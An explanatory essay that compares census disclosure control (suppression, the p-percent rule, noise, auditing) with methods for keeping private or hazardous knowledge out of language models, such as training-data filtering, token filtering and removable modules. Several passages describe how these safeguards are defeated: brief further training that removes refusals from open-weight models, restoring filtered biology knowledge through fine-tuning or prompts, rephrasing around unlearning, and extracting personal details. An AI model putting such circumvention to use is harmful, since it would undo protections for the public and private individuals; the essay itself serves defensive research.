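# Census disclosure control and keeping dangerous or private knowledge out of AI model outputs

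## How published information can reveal what was withheld

Disclosure control is the set of methods that statistical agencies use to publish figures about a population without revealing facts about an identifiable person or firm. Agencies in the United States call it disclosure avoidance. Agencies need these methods because people want results in as much detail as possible, but detailed results can reveal facts about individuals.

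Companies that build AI models now face a similar problem. They want a model to answer freely and well without reciting private text from its training data or supplying knowledge that would help someone do serious harm. Some researchers have proposed treating AI safety the way statisticians treat privacy. Whether that works depends on what the two problems have in common.

### What an agency publishes, and what the law forbids

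A census office collects names, addresses, family relationships, race, employment, education and income. It publishes summaries by state, county and district, which governments use to draw electoral districts and set funding for public services (Anderson, *Inference Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*).

The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a guide for European statistical offices, defines the main forms of statistical publication. A frequency table counts people, for instance the unemployed in a region. A magnitude table adds up amounts, such as the turnover of all firms in one industry. Microdata are individual records, one row per respondent, which agencies release only after removing names and usually much other information.

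Section 9 of Title 13 of the US Code, which the Census Bureau's *Title 13* page sets out in full, requires staff of the Department of Commerce, including the Census Bureau, to keep census answers confidential. They may use the answers only for statistical purposes, and only sworn officers and employees may examine an individual report. They may not make "any publication whereby the data furnished by any particular establishment or individual" can be identified. Even a copy of a census report that a firm keeps in its own files is immune from legal process. Section 214 sets the penalty for wrongful disclosure at a fine of up to $5,000, up to five years in prison, or both. Confidentiality laws of this kind generally cover all respondent information regardless of its sensitivity, according to *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023).

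Agencies do not aim for zero risk, although the ban on publications that identify respondents is absolute if read literally. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22*, a US government reference, aims for a "very small" risk. The British equivalent, the Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), says that no agency can eliminate the risk. It adds that caution matters in practice because statistics depend on respondents who trust the office with their answers.

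### Learning who someone is, and learning something about them

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of disclosure. Identity disclosure means learning whom a record or table cell describes, and attribute disclosure means learning a new fact about a known person. sdcTools' *Frequency tables*, the online version of the European handbook's chapter on counts, illustrates both with small invented tables.

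A table of marital status by sex can lead to identity disclosure. One such table covers 70 people in one area and counts 17 married women, 4 divorced women and 1 single woman. A neighbour who knows the single woman can tell which cell is hers.

The agency then publishes a second table from the same data, which adds hours worked. The entries for single women are 0, 0 and 1, with the 1 in the lowest band, 15 hours or less. The neighbour now knows roughly how much the woman works, which is called attribute disclosure.

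Most of the harm in this pair comes from the second table, though the first made it possible. But an attribute can leak without anyone being singled out. In another of the chapter's tables, all six married residents work full time, so anyone who knows that a resident is married also knows that they work full time. No cell in that row contains a 1, so a rule that flags small counts would miss the leak unless it also flagged zeros.

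Two tables that are each safe to publish can also reveal private information when combined. Suppose one table counts 6 men working under 20 hours and 9 working 20 to 39. Another uses different bands and counts 7 men working under 25 hours and 8 working 25 to 39. Subtracting 6 from 7 shows that exactly one man works between 20 and 24 hours, a figure that appears in neither table. Statisticians call this differencing. Because of it, an agency cannot judge whether a table is safe to publish without looking at everything else it has published from the same data.

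Duncan and Lambert's *The Risk of Disclosure for Microdata*, an early attempt to treat disclosure mathematically, credits the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius with a broader definition, under which disclosure occurs whenever a release lets someone estimate a person's value more accurately than they could without it. Duncan and Lambert call this inferential disclosure. Applied strictly, the definition would count almost any useful statistic as a disclosure, since a table of nurses' average pay improves a stranger's guess about every nurse's pay. But it usefully compares what people can work out with the release to what they could work out without it.

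### The methods in brief

The Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard S1* requires disclosure avoidance techniques and lists more than a dozen, most of which fall into a few groups.

Suppression means withholding selected figures. Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* gives the example of refusing to publish any count of people below 5. An agency that does this usually has to withhold some harmless figures as well, or readers could work out the missing ones from the totals.

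Coarsening means publishing less detail: an age range for a date of birth, a state for a county.

Noise infusion means randomly changing the data or the published figures, by adding small random numbers or by swapping details between similar households in different places. An agency can use differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the output, to work out how much protection a given amount of noise provides.

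Query auditing suits a database that outsiders can query. The system checks each new query against those it has already answered, and refuses to answer if the answers together would reveal a protected fact.

### Choosing a point between risk and usefulness

Every one of these methods reduces utility, meaning how useful the results remain to legitimate users. *Disclosure Risk vs. Data Utility* (Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes, 2001) presents a graph for weighing that loss against the risk of disclosure. One axis is a numerical measure of disclosure risk, R, and the other is a numerical measure of utility, U. Each possible release is a point on the graph, ranging from publishing nothing, where both are low, to publishing the raw data, where both are high. An agency sets the highest risk it will tolerate and then looks for the most useful release within that limit.

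Duncan and colleagues' first illustration uses an experiment by Kim and Winkler on a public file of 64,998 records from a 1993 US housing survey. Kim and Winkler added noise to the file, then took 771 original records with unusual combinations of answers and tried to find them in the altered version. Duncan and colleagues measured risk as the share of the 771 that could be matched correctly, and utility as 1/(1 + λ²), where λ² is the amount of noise. Raising λ² from 0.0049 to 0.2333 cut utility from about 0.995 to 0.81, and raising it to 9 cut utility to 0.1. Risk fell only slightly, staying between 10 and 17 per cent over the whole range. Duncan and colleagues concluded that raising λ² beyond about 0.2 had little value for these data. The test was harsh, since the attacker held the original file and the targets were chosen for their unusual answers.

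They also worked out a simple case algebraically. An agency holds *n* values with variance σ² (a measure of how spread out they are) and adds to each a random error with variance λ². For a user who wants the average, utility is

U = n / (σ² + λ²),

the reciprocal of the expected squared error. Now take a snooper, their word for someone with legitimate access to the release and illegitimate aims. If the snooper can tell which altered record belongs to the target, only the added error stands in the way, and

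R = 1 / λ²,

which is infinite when the agency adds no noise. A snooper who cannot pick out the record can do no better than guess the average. For a target at a typical distance from that average, the risk is then

R = n / ((n + 1)σ² + λ²),

which stays below 1/σ² however little noise there is. In their numerical example, with a tolerable risk of 5, the agency needs a λ² of 0.21 against the snooper who can find the record and no noise at all against the one who cannot.

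The same release can lie at very different heights on the graph, depending on what the attacker already knows. The graph also doesn't settle the hardest choice, which is how much risk to tolerate. Hundepool and colleagues treat that as a matter for standards and policy rather than mathematics.

### What a language model is, and what it can reveal

A language model is a program that calculates how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, given the text before it. Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models*, describe how developers make one. In pre-training, developers adjust the program's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it better predicts each next token in a vast body of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller collection of text suited to a particular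 task. The smaller collection is more likely to contain private documents. The finished model writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

Training rewards a correct prediction whether it comes from a general pattern or from repeating a passage word for word, so models memorise some of their training text. Smith and colleagues collected early measurements showing that GPT-2, a small model by present standards, could reproduce training passages of more than 1,000 words, and that the larger GPT-J had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data. Memorisation increased with model size and with how often a passage recurred in the data.

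In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.2 for personal details of 28 public figures and told it not to search the internet. It gave a precise birth date every time, a consistent email address in 58 per cent of cases and a consistent home address in 54 per cent. Consistent answers are weaker evidence of leakage than correct ones, and celebrities' birth dates are rarely secret. But the sample also included federal judges, and a leaked home address could put them in physical danger.

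*Beyond Disclosure*, a legal analysis by KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), points out that a model need not hold a personal detail as a separate record that someone could look up, correct or delete. It distinguishes latent risk, when the model has memorised something that nobody has yet extracted, from actual disclosure. A census office's files carry a comparable latent risk, but the office knows which files it needs to secure.

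Hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that would materially help someone cause serious harm, raises a separate worry. A model can produce it by combining general patterns and putting them in new words, without repeating a passage from any document. Biological weapons are the usual example. The International AI Safety Report (2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing such weapons. The tests did not show that the models would give this help.

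### Four differences between the two problems

A census office protects records that each concern a particular person, household or firm. Removing a record removes the secret and barely changes the national totals. Private text in a model is often like this. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) uses a definition under which a string is "k-eidetic memorized" if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most *k* training examples. Privacy concern increases as *k* gets smaller, so a name and phone number found in one document matter more than a common word.

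A large *k* does not make a dangerous fact safe, because the fact may appear in hundreds of papers and deleting any one of them changes little. Ha and colleagues encounter the same difference between private and dangerous information when they try to repair a trained model. To protect a birthday, they need to break only the link between a person and a date, and can leave both in the model. Removing a whole concept means breaking all of its links, which tends to damage related knowledge.

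Statisticians have occasionally worried about protecting general patterns too. Duncan and Lambert mention work by Palley and Simonoff on hiding a relationship that holds across a whole population, and they suggest this could matter for the US tax authority's confidential model of taxpayer compliance. Unusual records are ordinarily the dangerous ones because they are easy to recognise. But when the secret is a general pattern, Palley and Simonoff considered data without unusual records more revealing, because the pattern shows up more clearly.

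Only the Census Bureau holds the full set of census answers. Outsiders hold fragments, and Duncan and colleagues warn that voter lists and marketing databases can supply the names that an agency has removed. Still, most people have no other way to get an answer that the agency withholds. Hazardous knowledge, by contrast, is already partly public in libraries and journals, so keeping it out of a model's answers protects only against what the model would add to what an attacker could know or do without it. That addition might be large for a novice who could not find or understand the sources, and close to nothing for a specialist. Ha and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the personal fact has already disappeared from the internet and public records, which no developer can assume about published science.

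Anderson states the basic condition for a statistical database: if *D* is the set of statistics that the agency discloses and *P* the set it must protect, then *D* and *P* must not overlap. Checking this for a large collection of tables is laborious, but an agency can write down the cells and the sums that connect them. With a language model, nobody can list all the sentences that would convey a dangerous fact, or all the questions that might draw it out. Ha and colleagues note that unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, often fails when someone rephrases the question.

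Adding noise also works less well for text than for census data, because a population count that is off by two is still useful, but a sentence with a random error may be false. Ha and colleagues accept false output deliberately and train the model to give an invented birthday or address in place of the real one.

An agency can study a table for months before releasing it, while a model answers whoever asks, and each answer may add a little to what earlier ones revealed. Anderson regards the two situations as mathematically the same, because only a certain number of questions about a given body of data are safe to answer, and the agency either chooses them in advance or decides as they arrive. In practice, the two situations need different defences. Duncan and Lambert left successive queries out of their analysis because an attacker who can keep asking uses different strategies from one who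 has a fixed file.

The contrast is less sharp than it was, because some government departments now offer online tools that let the public build their own tables. Users can request a very large number of different tables, including two that differ by only a few people. The Government Analysis Function's approach is to protect the data twice, once in the underlying records and again in each table as the tool produces it.

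## Withheld figures in US business statistics

Suppression is the oldest and still the most common way of protecting business tables, according to the Census Bureau report *Legacy Techniques and Current Research in Disclosure Avoidance* (McKenna and Haubach, 2019). Two of the Bureau's series show how it works. Each year, County Business Patterns gives the number of establishments, their employment and their payroll for roughly 1,000 industries in each US county. The economic census, taken in years ending in 2 and 7, also covers sales. An establishment is a single place of business, such as a shop or plant, and a firm may own many.

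Anyone in a county's beer trade knows which breweries operate there, so their identities are rarely secret. The sensitive information is a brewery's payroll or sales, which a competitor could use. One plant can also employ most of a county's workers in its industry, which makes the county's total for that industry nearly the same as the plant's own figure.

### When a cell is too revealing to publish

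The simplest test counts the firms in a cell. If there is only one, the total is that firm's figure. If there are two, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. Three is the smallest number that prevents this, provided that no two of the firms share their figures.

The Bureau's 1930 census of business already required at least three establishments in a cell, as McKenna recounts in *A History of the Economic Census and Disclosure Avoidance* (2019). The Bureau had also noticed that this rule was weak when one establishment was so large that a state's total came close to revealing its output, even with several small rivals in the same cell. It withheld those totals too, though its criterion for dominance is unclear.

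By the 1977 economic census, the Bureau had an explicit criterion, the (*n*, *k*) rule, under which it withheld a cell if the *n* largest establishments accounted for more than *k* per cent of the total. In 2002 it switched to the p-percent rule, which is based on what a competitor could work out. Under this rule, a cell is sensitive if its total, minus the two largest contributions, is less than *p* per cent of the largest (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025, *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*).

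Suppose the firms in a cell have total sales of 100. Firm A sold 80, firm B sold 15, and a few small firms sold the remaining 5. B can subtract its own 15 from the total and learn that A sold at most 85. That estimate is too high by 5, the small firms' sales, so B knows A's sales to within about 6 per cent. With *p* set at 10, the small firms' sales would have to total at least 8, which is 10 per cent of A's 80, for the agency to publish the cell. They total only 5, so the agency withholds it. The small firms have less to subtract, so their estimates of A's sales are worse than B's, which is why the rule is based only on B's estimate.

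The two rules can give different results. Suppose that in another cell with a total of 100, two firms sold 46 each and the others sold 8 between them. Under an (*n*, *k*) rule with *n* at 2 and *k* at 90, the agency would withhold the total. But if the agency published it, either large firm could subtract its own 46 and learn only that the other sold at most 54, which is 17 per cent above the true figure. The p-percent rule lets the agency publish because the remainder of 8 is well above 10 per cent of 46.

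McKenna and Haubach note that the Bureau never reveals its value of *p*. In the second cell, a firm that knew *p* was 10 could infer from the publication of the total that the remainder was at least a tenth of the largest firm's sales. It could then lower its estimate of its rival's sales from 54 to about 49, within 7 per cent of the truth.

### Hiding the extra cells

Withholding only the sensitive cell is seldom enough, because readers can use the table's totals to calculate it. The invented table below shows employment in two towns. North's brewing figure is the sensitive one.

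| | Brewing | Bottling | Baking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 12 | 30 | 8 | 50 |
| South | 25 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 37 | 35 | 28 | 100 |

If the agency hides only North's brewing figure of 12, a reader can recover it by subtracting South's 25 from the brewing total of 37, or by subtracting North's other figures, 30 and 8, from its total of 50. Hiding South's brewing figure as well blocks only the first calculation. Every row and column with a hidden figure needs at least two hidden figures, so the smallest pattern that works is a rectangle of four cells, such as the brewing and bottling figures for North and South.

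The agency therefore withholds three harmless figures to protect one. This is called complementary suppression, which the textbook chapter *Inference Control* credits to Tore Dalenius. The number of withheld figures grows quickly as tables become more detailed. In a table with *m* attributes, hiding one cell generally means hiding 2<sup>*m*</sup> − 1 others, so splitting this table by the workers' sex would raise the number of extra cells from three to seven.

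The published totals limit what the four hidden figures can be. North's row leaves 42 people for brewing and bottling together, so if North's brewing employment is *x*, its bottling employment is 42 − *x*. South's brewing figure is then 37 − *x*, and its bottling figure is 35 − (42 − *x*), or *x* − 7. None of these can be negative, so *x* can be any whole number from 7 to 37.

But all four hidden figures depend on the same unknown, so anyone who knows one of them can work out the rest. If South has a single bottling company, its owner knows that it employs 5 people. The owner can then set *x* − 7 equal to 5, find that *x* = 12, and calculate the other three figures.

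An agency that checks each cell separately will miss this. McKenna describes a remedy called the supercell, which the Bureau introduced for the 2017 economic census. The software combines the hidden cells in a row or column and applies the p-percent rule to all their firms together. In the example, the two bottling cells would total 35. If North also has only one bottler, the supercell contains two firms and no remainder, so it fails the test.

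### Checking a pattern, and choosing one

Real tables have too many linked cells to do this algebra by hand. Agencies use linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest possible value of a quantity when the unknowns must satisfy certain equations and inequalities. These equations and inequalities can add or subtract the unknowns and multiply them by fixed numbers, but can't multiply them by each other.

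To audit a table, the agency treats each hidden cell as an unknown. It writes an equation for every published total and adds the condition that no cell can be negative. Software then finds the smallest and largest values each hidden cell could have. For North's brewing figure, these would be 7 and 37.

Laura Zayatz wrote the Bureau's first audit program of this kind in 1992. It compared the range for each hidden cell with the range it needed, and listed the cells that fell short. Staff then added more suppressions by hand. Sometimes a range was wide enough but too far to one side of the true value. McKenna reports that many people consider this acceptable and call it sliding protection.

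Choosing which cells to hide is harder than checking a choice already made. In the example, the agency could hide the baking figures instead of the bottling ones. It would still hide four cells, but the three extra ones would contain 53 jobs rather than 60. However, readers could then work out that North's brewing figure lies between 0 and 20, a narrower range than if bottling were hidden. The Bureau's early software counted every hidden cell as an equal loss, so the two patterns would tie. Its later software measured the loss by the value in each cell, and hiding baking would be the better choice by that measure if a range of 0 to 20 is wide enough.

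Each cell is either hidden or shown, so the number of possible patterns doubles with each additional cell, and 40 candidate cells allow more than a trillion. Salazar-González (2002), in *A Unified Mathematical Programming Framework for different Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods*, writes the choice of pattern as an integer linear program, in which some unknowns can take only whole values. Because a cell cannot be partly hidden, this program cannot rely on the gradual adjustments that make ordinary linear programs quick to solve. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method finds the best pattern quickly for every table. Some versions of the audit are similarly hard, and de Waal and Coutinho (2020), in *Solving the Disclosure Auditing Problem for Secondary Cell Suppression*, replace one large integer problem with a series of smaller linear ones.

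The Bureau has therefore had to use shortcuts. In 1992 it used a fast method that worked well for two-dimensional tables but sometimes underprotected cells in three-dimensional ones. The software also could not process all the linked tables at once, so staff ran parts of the data repeatedly and carried the suppressions from one part to the next. From the 2007 census on, faster commercial software reduced both missing and unnecessary suppressions, but it still cannot process a whole economic census in one run.

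Suppression also made it difficult to publish new tables from old data. When the United States changed its industry classification in 1997, the Bureau wanted to publish tables comparing the old and new categories. These tables would have linked two sets of suppressions that the Bureau had designed separately. It could produce them only for very large areas, and it withheld more than it needed to.

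### Filling in County Business Patterns

Economists could use the same equations as the auditors to estimate the missing figures. Eckert, Fort and colleagues (2020) did this in *Imputing Missing Values in the US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns*, using the county, state and national files for 1975 to 2016. Between 55 and 70 per cent of the most detailed county figures in these files were missing, depending on the year. The Bureau had published a range, such as 0 to 19 or 20 to 99, for each missing employment figure.

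Each hidden figure had to lie within its range. County figures also had to add up to the state figure, state figures to the national figure, and figures for detailed industries to those for broader ones (for some older industry codes, the detailed figures only had to total no more than the broader one). Many sets of numbers satisfy these rules, so Eckert and colleagues chose the set closest overall to the midpoints of the published ranges. This meant solving a linear program with 5 to 7 million unknowns for each year, which took about 20 minutes on a Yale computing cluster. In 14 of the years, errors in the files made it impossible to satisfy every rule, so the researchers first made the smallest corrections that would allow a solution.

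Their extracts for Autauga County, Alabama, show how subtraction can narrow the range of a withheld figure. In 1990 the county's general building contractors employed 123 people, 68 of them in one branch. The Bureau withheld the figure for another branch and gave its range as 20 to 99. Subtracting 68 from 123 lowers the upper limit to 55. In 2010 the county had 33 employees in forestry, fishing and agricultural support, of whom 27 worked in forestry and logging. The Bureau withheld the figure for support activities and gave its range as 0 to 19, but subtracting 27 from 33 gives 6. By then the Bureau was adding noise of up to 2 per cent to each published figure, so the withheld figure lies between 4.7 and 7.3.

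It is hard to tell how accurate the full set of estimates is, because Eckert and colleagues did not compare them with the true hidden figures. Their county figures add up to the national total exactly until 1997, fall about 1 per cent short until 2002, and are within half a per cent after that. But the method forces the figures to add up, so this mostly confirms that the program worked. They also compared their results with a rival dataset and found correlations of about 96 per cent or higher in every period. But that comparison included the cells the Bureau had published, where the two should agree, and the rival method relied on much the same rules.

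Most of the estimates sit at the midpoint of the published range, which economists had often used already. Eckert and colleagues warn that their figures are not guaranteed to be the true ones. A complete and consistent dataset may be good enough for research on regional economies. Someone trying to expose a particular firm would instead look for the minimum and maximum possible values of one cell, as an auditor does. The midpoint method does not measure how narrow those ranges are.

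Until 2017, the Census Bureau published the number of establishments even where it withheld employment. That year it began leaving out every cell with fewer than three establishments. A reader of the newer files cannot tell whether a missing row means a withheld figure or no businesses, and Eckert and colleagues could not apply their method directly to these files.

Figures published elsewhere can also reveal suppressed ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a similar series, the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, and withholds over 60 per cent of its more than 3.6 million cells. The states own the underlying data and can publish their own tables. Webb and colleagues point out that if Pennsylvania released extra figures about its businesses, someone could combine them with the federal tables to work out hidden figures for New York. The usual checks also test only for attacks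 that add, subtract and multiply by fixed numbers, not for attacks that use statistical models. Since the agency cannot tell what a new table might expose, it holds back new statistics it could otherwise produce.

### Why the Bureau switched to noise

The Census Bureau began using noise for its statistics on businesses without employees with the 2005 data, and for County Business Patterns with the 2007 data, according to a Bureau list of the affected series. It adopted noise mainly because the method could, in principle, let it publish a figure in every cell. The method was also simpler and quicker, and the Bureau no longer had to coordinate suppressions across tables.

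The Bureau multiplies each establishment's figures by a random number before tabulating them. McKenna and Haubach illustrate this with multipliers close to 1.1 or 0.9, though the real values are secret. The Bureau shifts the figures for all of a firm's establishments in the same direction to protect the firm's total too. The tables still add up, because the Bureau builds all of them from the same altered records.

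In the earlier example, A sold 80, B sold 15 and the small firms sold 5. If A's multiplier is 1.1, B's is 0.9 and the changes to the small firms cancel out, the published total is 106.5. B subtracts its own sales of 15 and estimates A's sales at 91.5, which is 14 per cent too high. If the two multipliers are swapped, the published total is 93.5 and B's estimate is 78.5, which is very close to the true figure. But B cannot tell which happened. In a cell with hundreds of firms of similar size, the increases and decreases mostly cancel out, so the total hardly changes.

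The U.S. Census Bureau's *County Business Patterns Methodology* explains that until 2015 the Bureau still withheld any cell that the noise had changed by 5 per cent or more. These were often the cells that it would have suppressed under the old system. Eckert and colleagues found a clear fall in the number of missing cells only after 2014.

Webb and colleagues, who favour newer methods, object that noise of this kind protects small establishments too little, distorts high-level totals, and is unworkable for the Quarterly Census. The main economic census never adopted it, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *2022 Economic Census Methodology* still describes cell suppression, sometimes with ranges in place of blanks. The Census Project reports in *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) that a 2026 Commerce Department order has since banned noise, leaving the Bureau with coarsening and suppression.

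### What carries over to AI

Withholding information protects it only if it cannot be worked out from what remains. Even if an agency removes most of a table, the rest may still reveal the figure it wanted to protect. Similarly, if a developer deletes documents about a dangerous subject before training a model, the model might infer the missing facts from the remaining documents. The developer cannot run an audit like the Bureau's and has to test the trained model to find out whether it can infer them.

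## Language models trained without documents on dangerous biology

Data filtering, which removes chosen documents before a model is trained, is the closest AI equivalent of suppression. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested it on dangerous biology. They trained a set of language models that differed mainly in what a filter had removed from the training text, then measured each model's knowledge.

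O'Brien and colleagues were mainly concerned with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer can't recall such a model or stop people from training it further, and a little further training is usually enough to make it stop refusing dangerous requests. They expected that it would be much harder to teach a model dangerous knowledge it had never acquired.

### A quiz that stands in for the hazard

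To measure dangerous knowledge without handling it, most researchers use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of multiple-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Subject experts wrote the questions to test facts that are harmless themselves but closely related to hazardous ones. The biology part has 1,273 questions on six topics, including the history of bioweapons and laboratory work with viruses. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores about 25 per cent.

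A high score shows that a model has learned the literature, but only trials with people can measure whether it could help someone carry out the work.

Some of the questions are also easy to guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. They also gave three language models only the four answer choices, without the question, and the models scored between 50 and 55 per cent. All three got the same 405 questions right, nearly a third of the set.

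O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 questions and used the remaining 868. Their unfiltered model scored 73 per cent on the guessable questions and only 43 per cent on the others. The researchers also made a fill-in version, in which the model is given only the question and they check which of the four answers it rates as most probable.

### How the filter worked

The filter began with a list of 6,178 technical terms. To make it, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model pick out terms from about 15,000 papers related to dangerous biology, then dropped those that were just as common in ordinary biology. A simple program flagged every training document that contained two or more of the listed terms.

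In the second stage, O'Brien and colleagues used a small classifier (a model trained to sort documents into categories) to select which of the flagged documents to remove. They had trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples. The word search took little computation and most documents did not reach the classifier, so the whole filter added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed to train a model.

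Each language model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained first on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and worked questions. A "strong" version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.42 per cent of documents in the first phase and 9.36 per cent in the second. A "weak" version used the classifier in the second phase only and removed 4.96 per cent of documents there. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so the filtered models trained on some of the remaining documents more than once.

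The word list flagged a lot of harmless text. In a test collection it found 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but only 44 per cent of what it flagged was relevant. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to check about 75,000 ordinary web pages that the list had flagged, and it classed only 11 per cent as relevant. If those pages were typical, the strong filter removed about eight harmless pages for each relevant one. A published sample of the list includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "immunosuppressive therapies", so the filter could easily have removed a page on organ transplants.

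Scores in the table are percentages. MMLU is a broad exam covering 57 subjects, and the last row averages the MMLU score with scores on three tests of reading and common sense.

| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Dangerous biology, fill-in | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

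On the fill-in questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, perhaps because seeing the four options together hinted at the answer. O'Brien and colleagues checked whether the filtered models were just less familiar with multiple-choice questions. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about 2 points, so the gap stayed about the same.

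The general scores hardly changed, but they are a coarse measure of lost utility. Only four of the 57 MMLU subjects are close to the filtered material, and a model could lose most of its knowledge of transplant medicine without much effect on its average score.

### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on the 24,453 papers in WMDP's collection on dangerous biology. Two passes through the collection took 10,000 steps (each adjusts the parameters once) and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training far longer than models with safeguards added after training, which had failed within several hundred steps in earlier studies. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid the safeguards added after training.

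The computing needed to overcome this resistance costs little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of one such run at about $50, assuming that a suitable collection of papers is available. O'Brien and colleagues think the collection is the real obstacle. WMDP's questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly hazardous material would take more expertise to assemble. Nobody has measured how good the collection would have to be.

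A user can also restore the knowledge without any training, by supplying it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on dangerous biology and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of chosen topics, largely prevented this. No combination of defences withstood further training and the abstract when both were used together.

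In both tests, someone gave the model the text that the filter had removed. A person with a difficult paper may still gain a lot from a model that can explain it, whereas a brewer who already has a rival's payroll figure gains nothing from a census table. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to look the information up could read it without the model, so the model would add only limited help, though more for a novice. Many models can now search the web, and filtering the training text doesn't affect what they find there.

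O'Brien and colleagues also tried something closer to noise infusion. They had a language model rewrite the papers with false statements and mixed the results into the training text, hoping that the models trained on it would learn the errors. It didn't work, and the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the false papers still taught the vocabulary of the subject, which made the quiz answers easier to guess.

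### Finer cuts

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a similar experiment on material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that their filter cut a model's WMDP score from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. They describe this as a 33 per cent reduction because it removed a third of the model's margin above chance, but the absolute drop was only 2.9 percentage points from an already low score. They found no significant loss on harmless tests at that setting, but stricter settings reduced the model's performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. They did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge.

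Chen and colleagues' attempts to improve the filter show how hard it is to judge one before training. They tested their classifiers on documents written by a language model. The most accurate one took too much computation to run on everything, so they used it to double-check what a classifier needing less computation had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than a model trained without a filter. The researchers suggest this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents.

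Outsiders know little about the filters in commercial use. O'Brien and colleagues found that several large developers mentioned filtering out harmful content, but none explained exactly what it had removed or how it had checked the effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal details from Beam's training text, but leaves filters for individual harms to future models.

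Filtering out whole documents is like withholding a whole table because one cell is sensitive. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Documents that pass a filter can still contain some of the material it was meant to remove. GPT-2, for example, was trained on English pages but still learned some French from phrases quoted in them.

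Rathi and Radford tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping biology, because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. Removing tokens damaged medicine as much as removing documents did, but damaged biology less. They measured the effect by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to become equally good at medicine. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was about a thirtieth of the usual amount after document filtering and less than a 7,000th after token filtering.

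When Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered models learned to do so better than the unfiltered one. One might have expected a model without knowledge of a subject to be bad at recognising requests it should refuse.

All filters miss some documents, and a few can be enough to teach a model the subject. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) therefore let the model train on everything, but confined what it learned from labelled dangerous text to a small set of parameters, which they then erased. In a test that aimed to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, filtering lost much of its effect when it missed even a few Spanish stories. Their method worked better because much of what the model learned from the unlabelled Spanish stories was also stored in the parameters they erased.

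Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several removable modules, one of them for virology. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. A developer could leave the module in place for approved users. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, an account of the same work, says that the company has not used the method in any Claude model and warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

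### Can a model work out the missing facts?

Even a perfect filter leaves open whether a model can infer the removed facts from the documents that remain.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models can infer a fact that no training example states. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five artificial tasks in which each example gave a small hint about the fact. In one task, the examples gave only the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. Afterwards the model could say the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning first. In some cases, the model inferred the fact after fine-tuning but not when given the same examples in its prompt. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and the ability was unreliable when the hidden fact was complicated.

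Like the totals in a table, the distances in this task determine the hidden fact, since a few of them are enough to fix a point on a map. The training examples also contained little except hints, whereas in real training text any hints about a dangerous fact are scattered among billions of unrelated sentences and may not determine the answer. Some facts about a virus follow from facts about its relatives, but others are experimental results that nobody could have predicted, and the remaining literature may not contain enough information to work those out.

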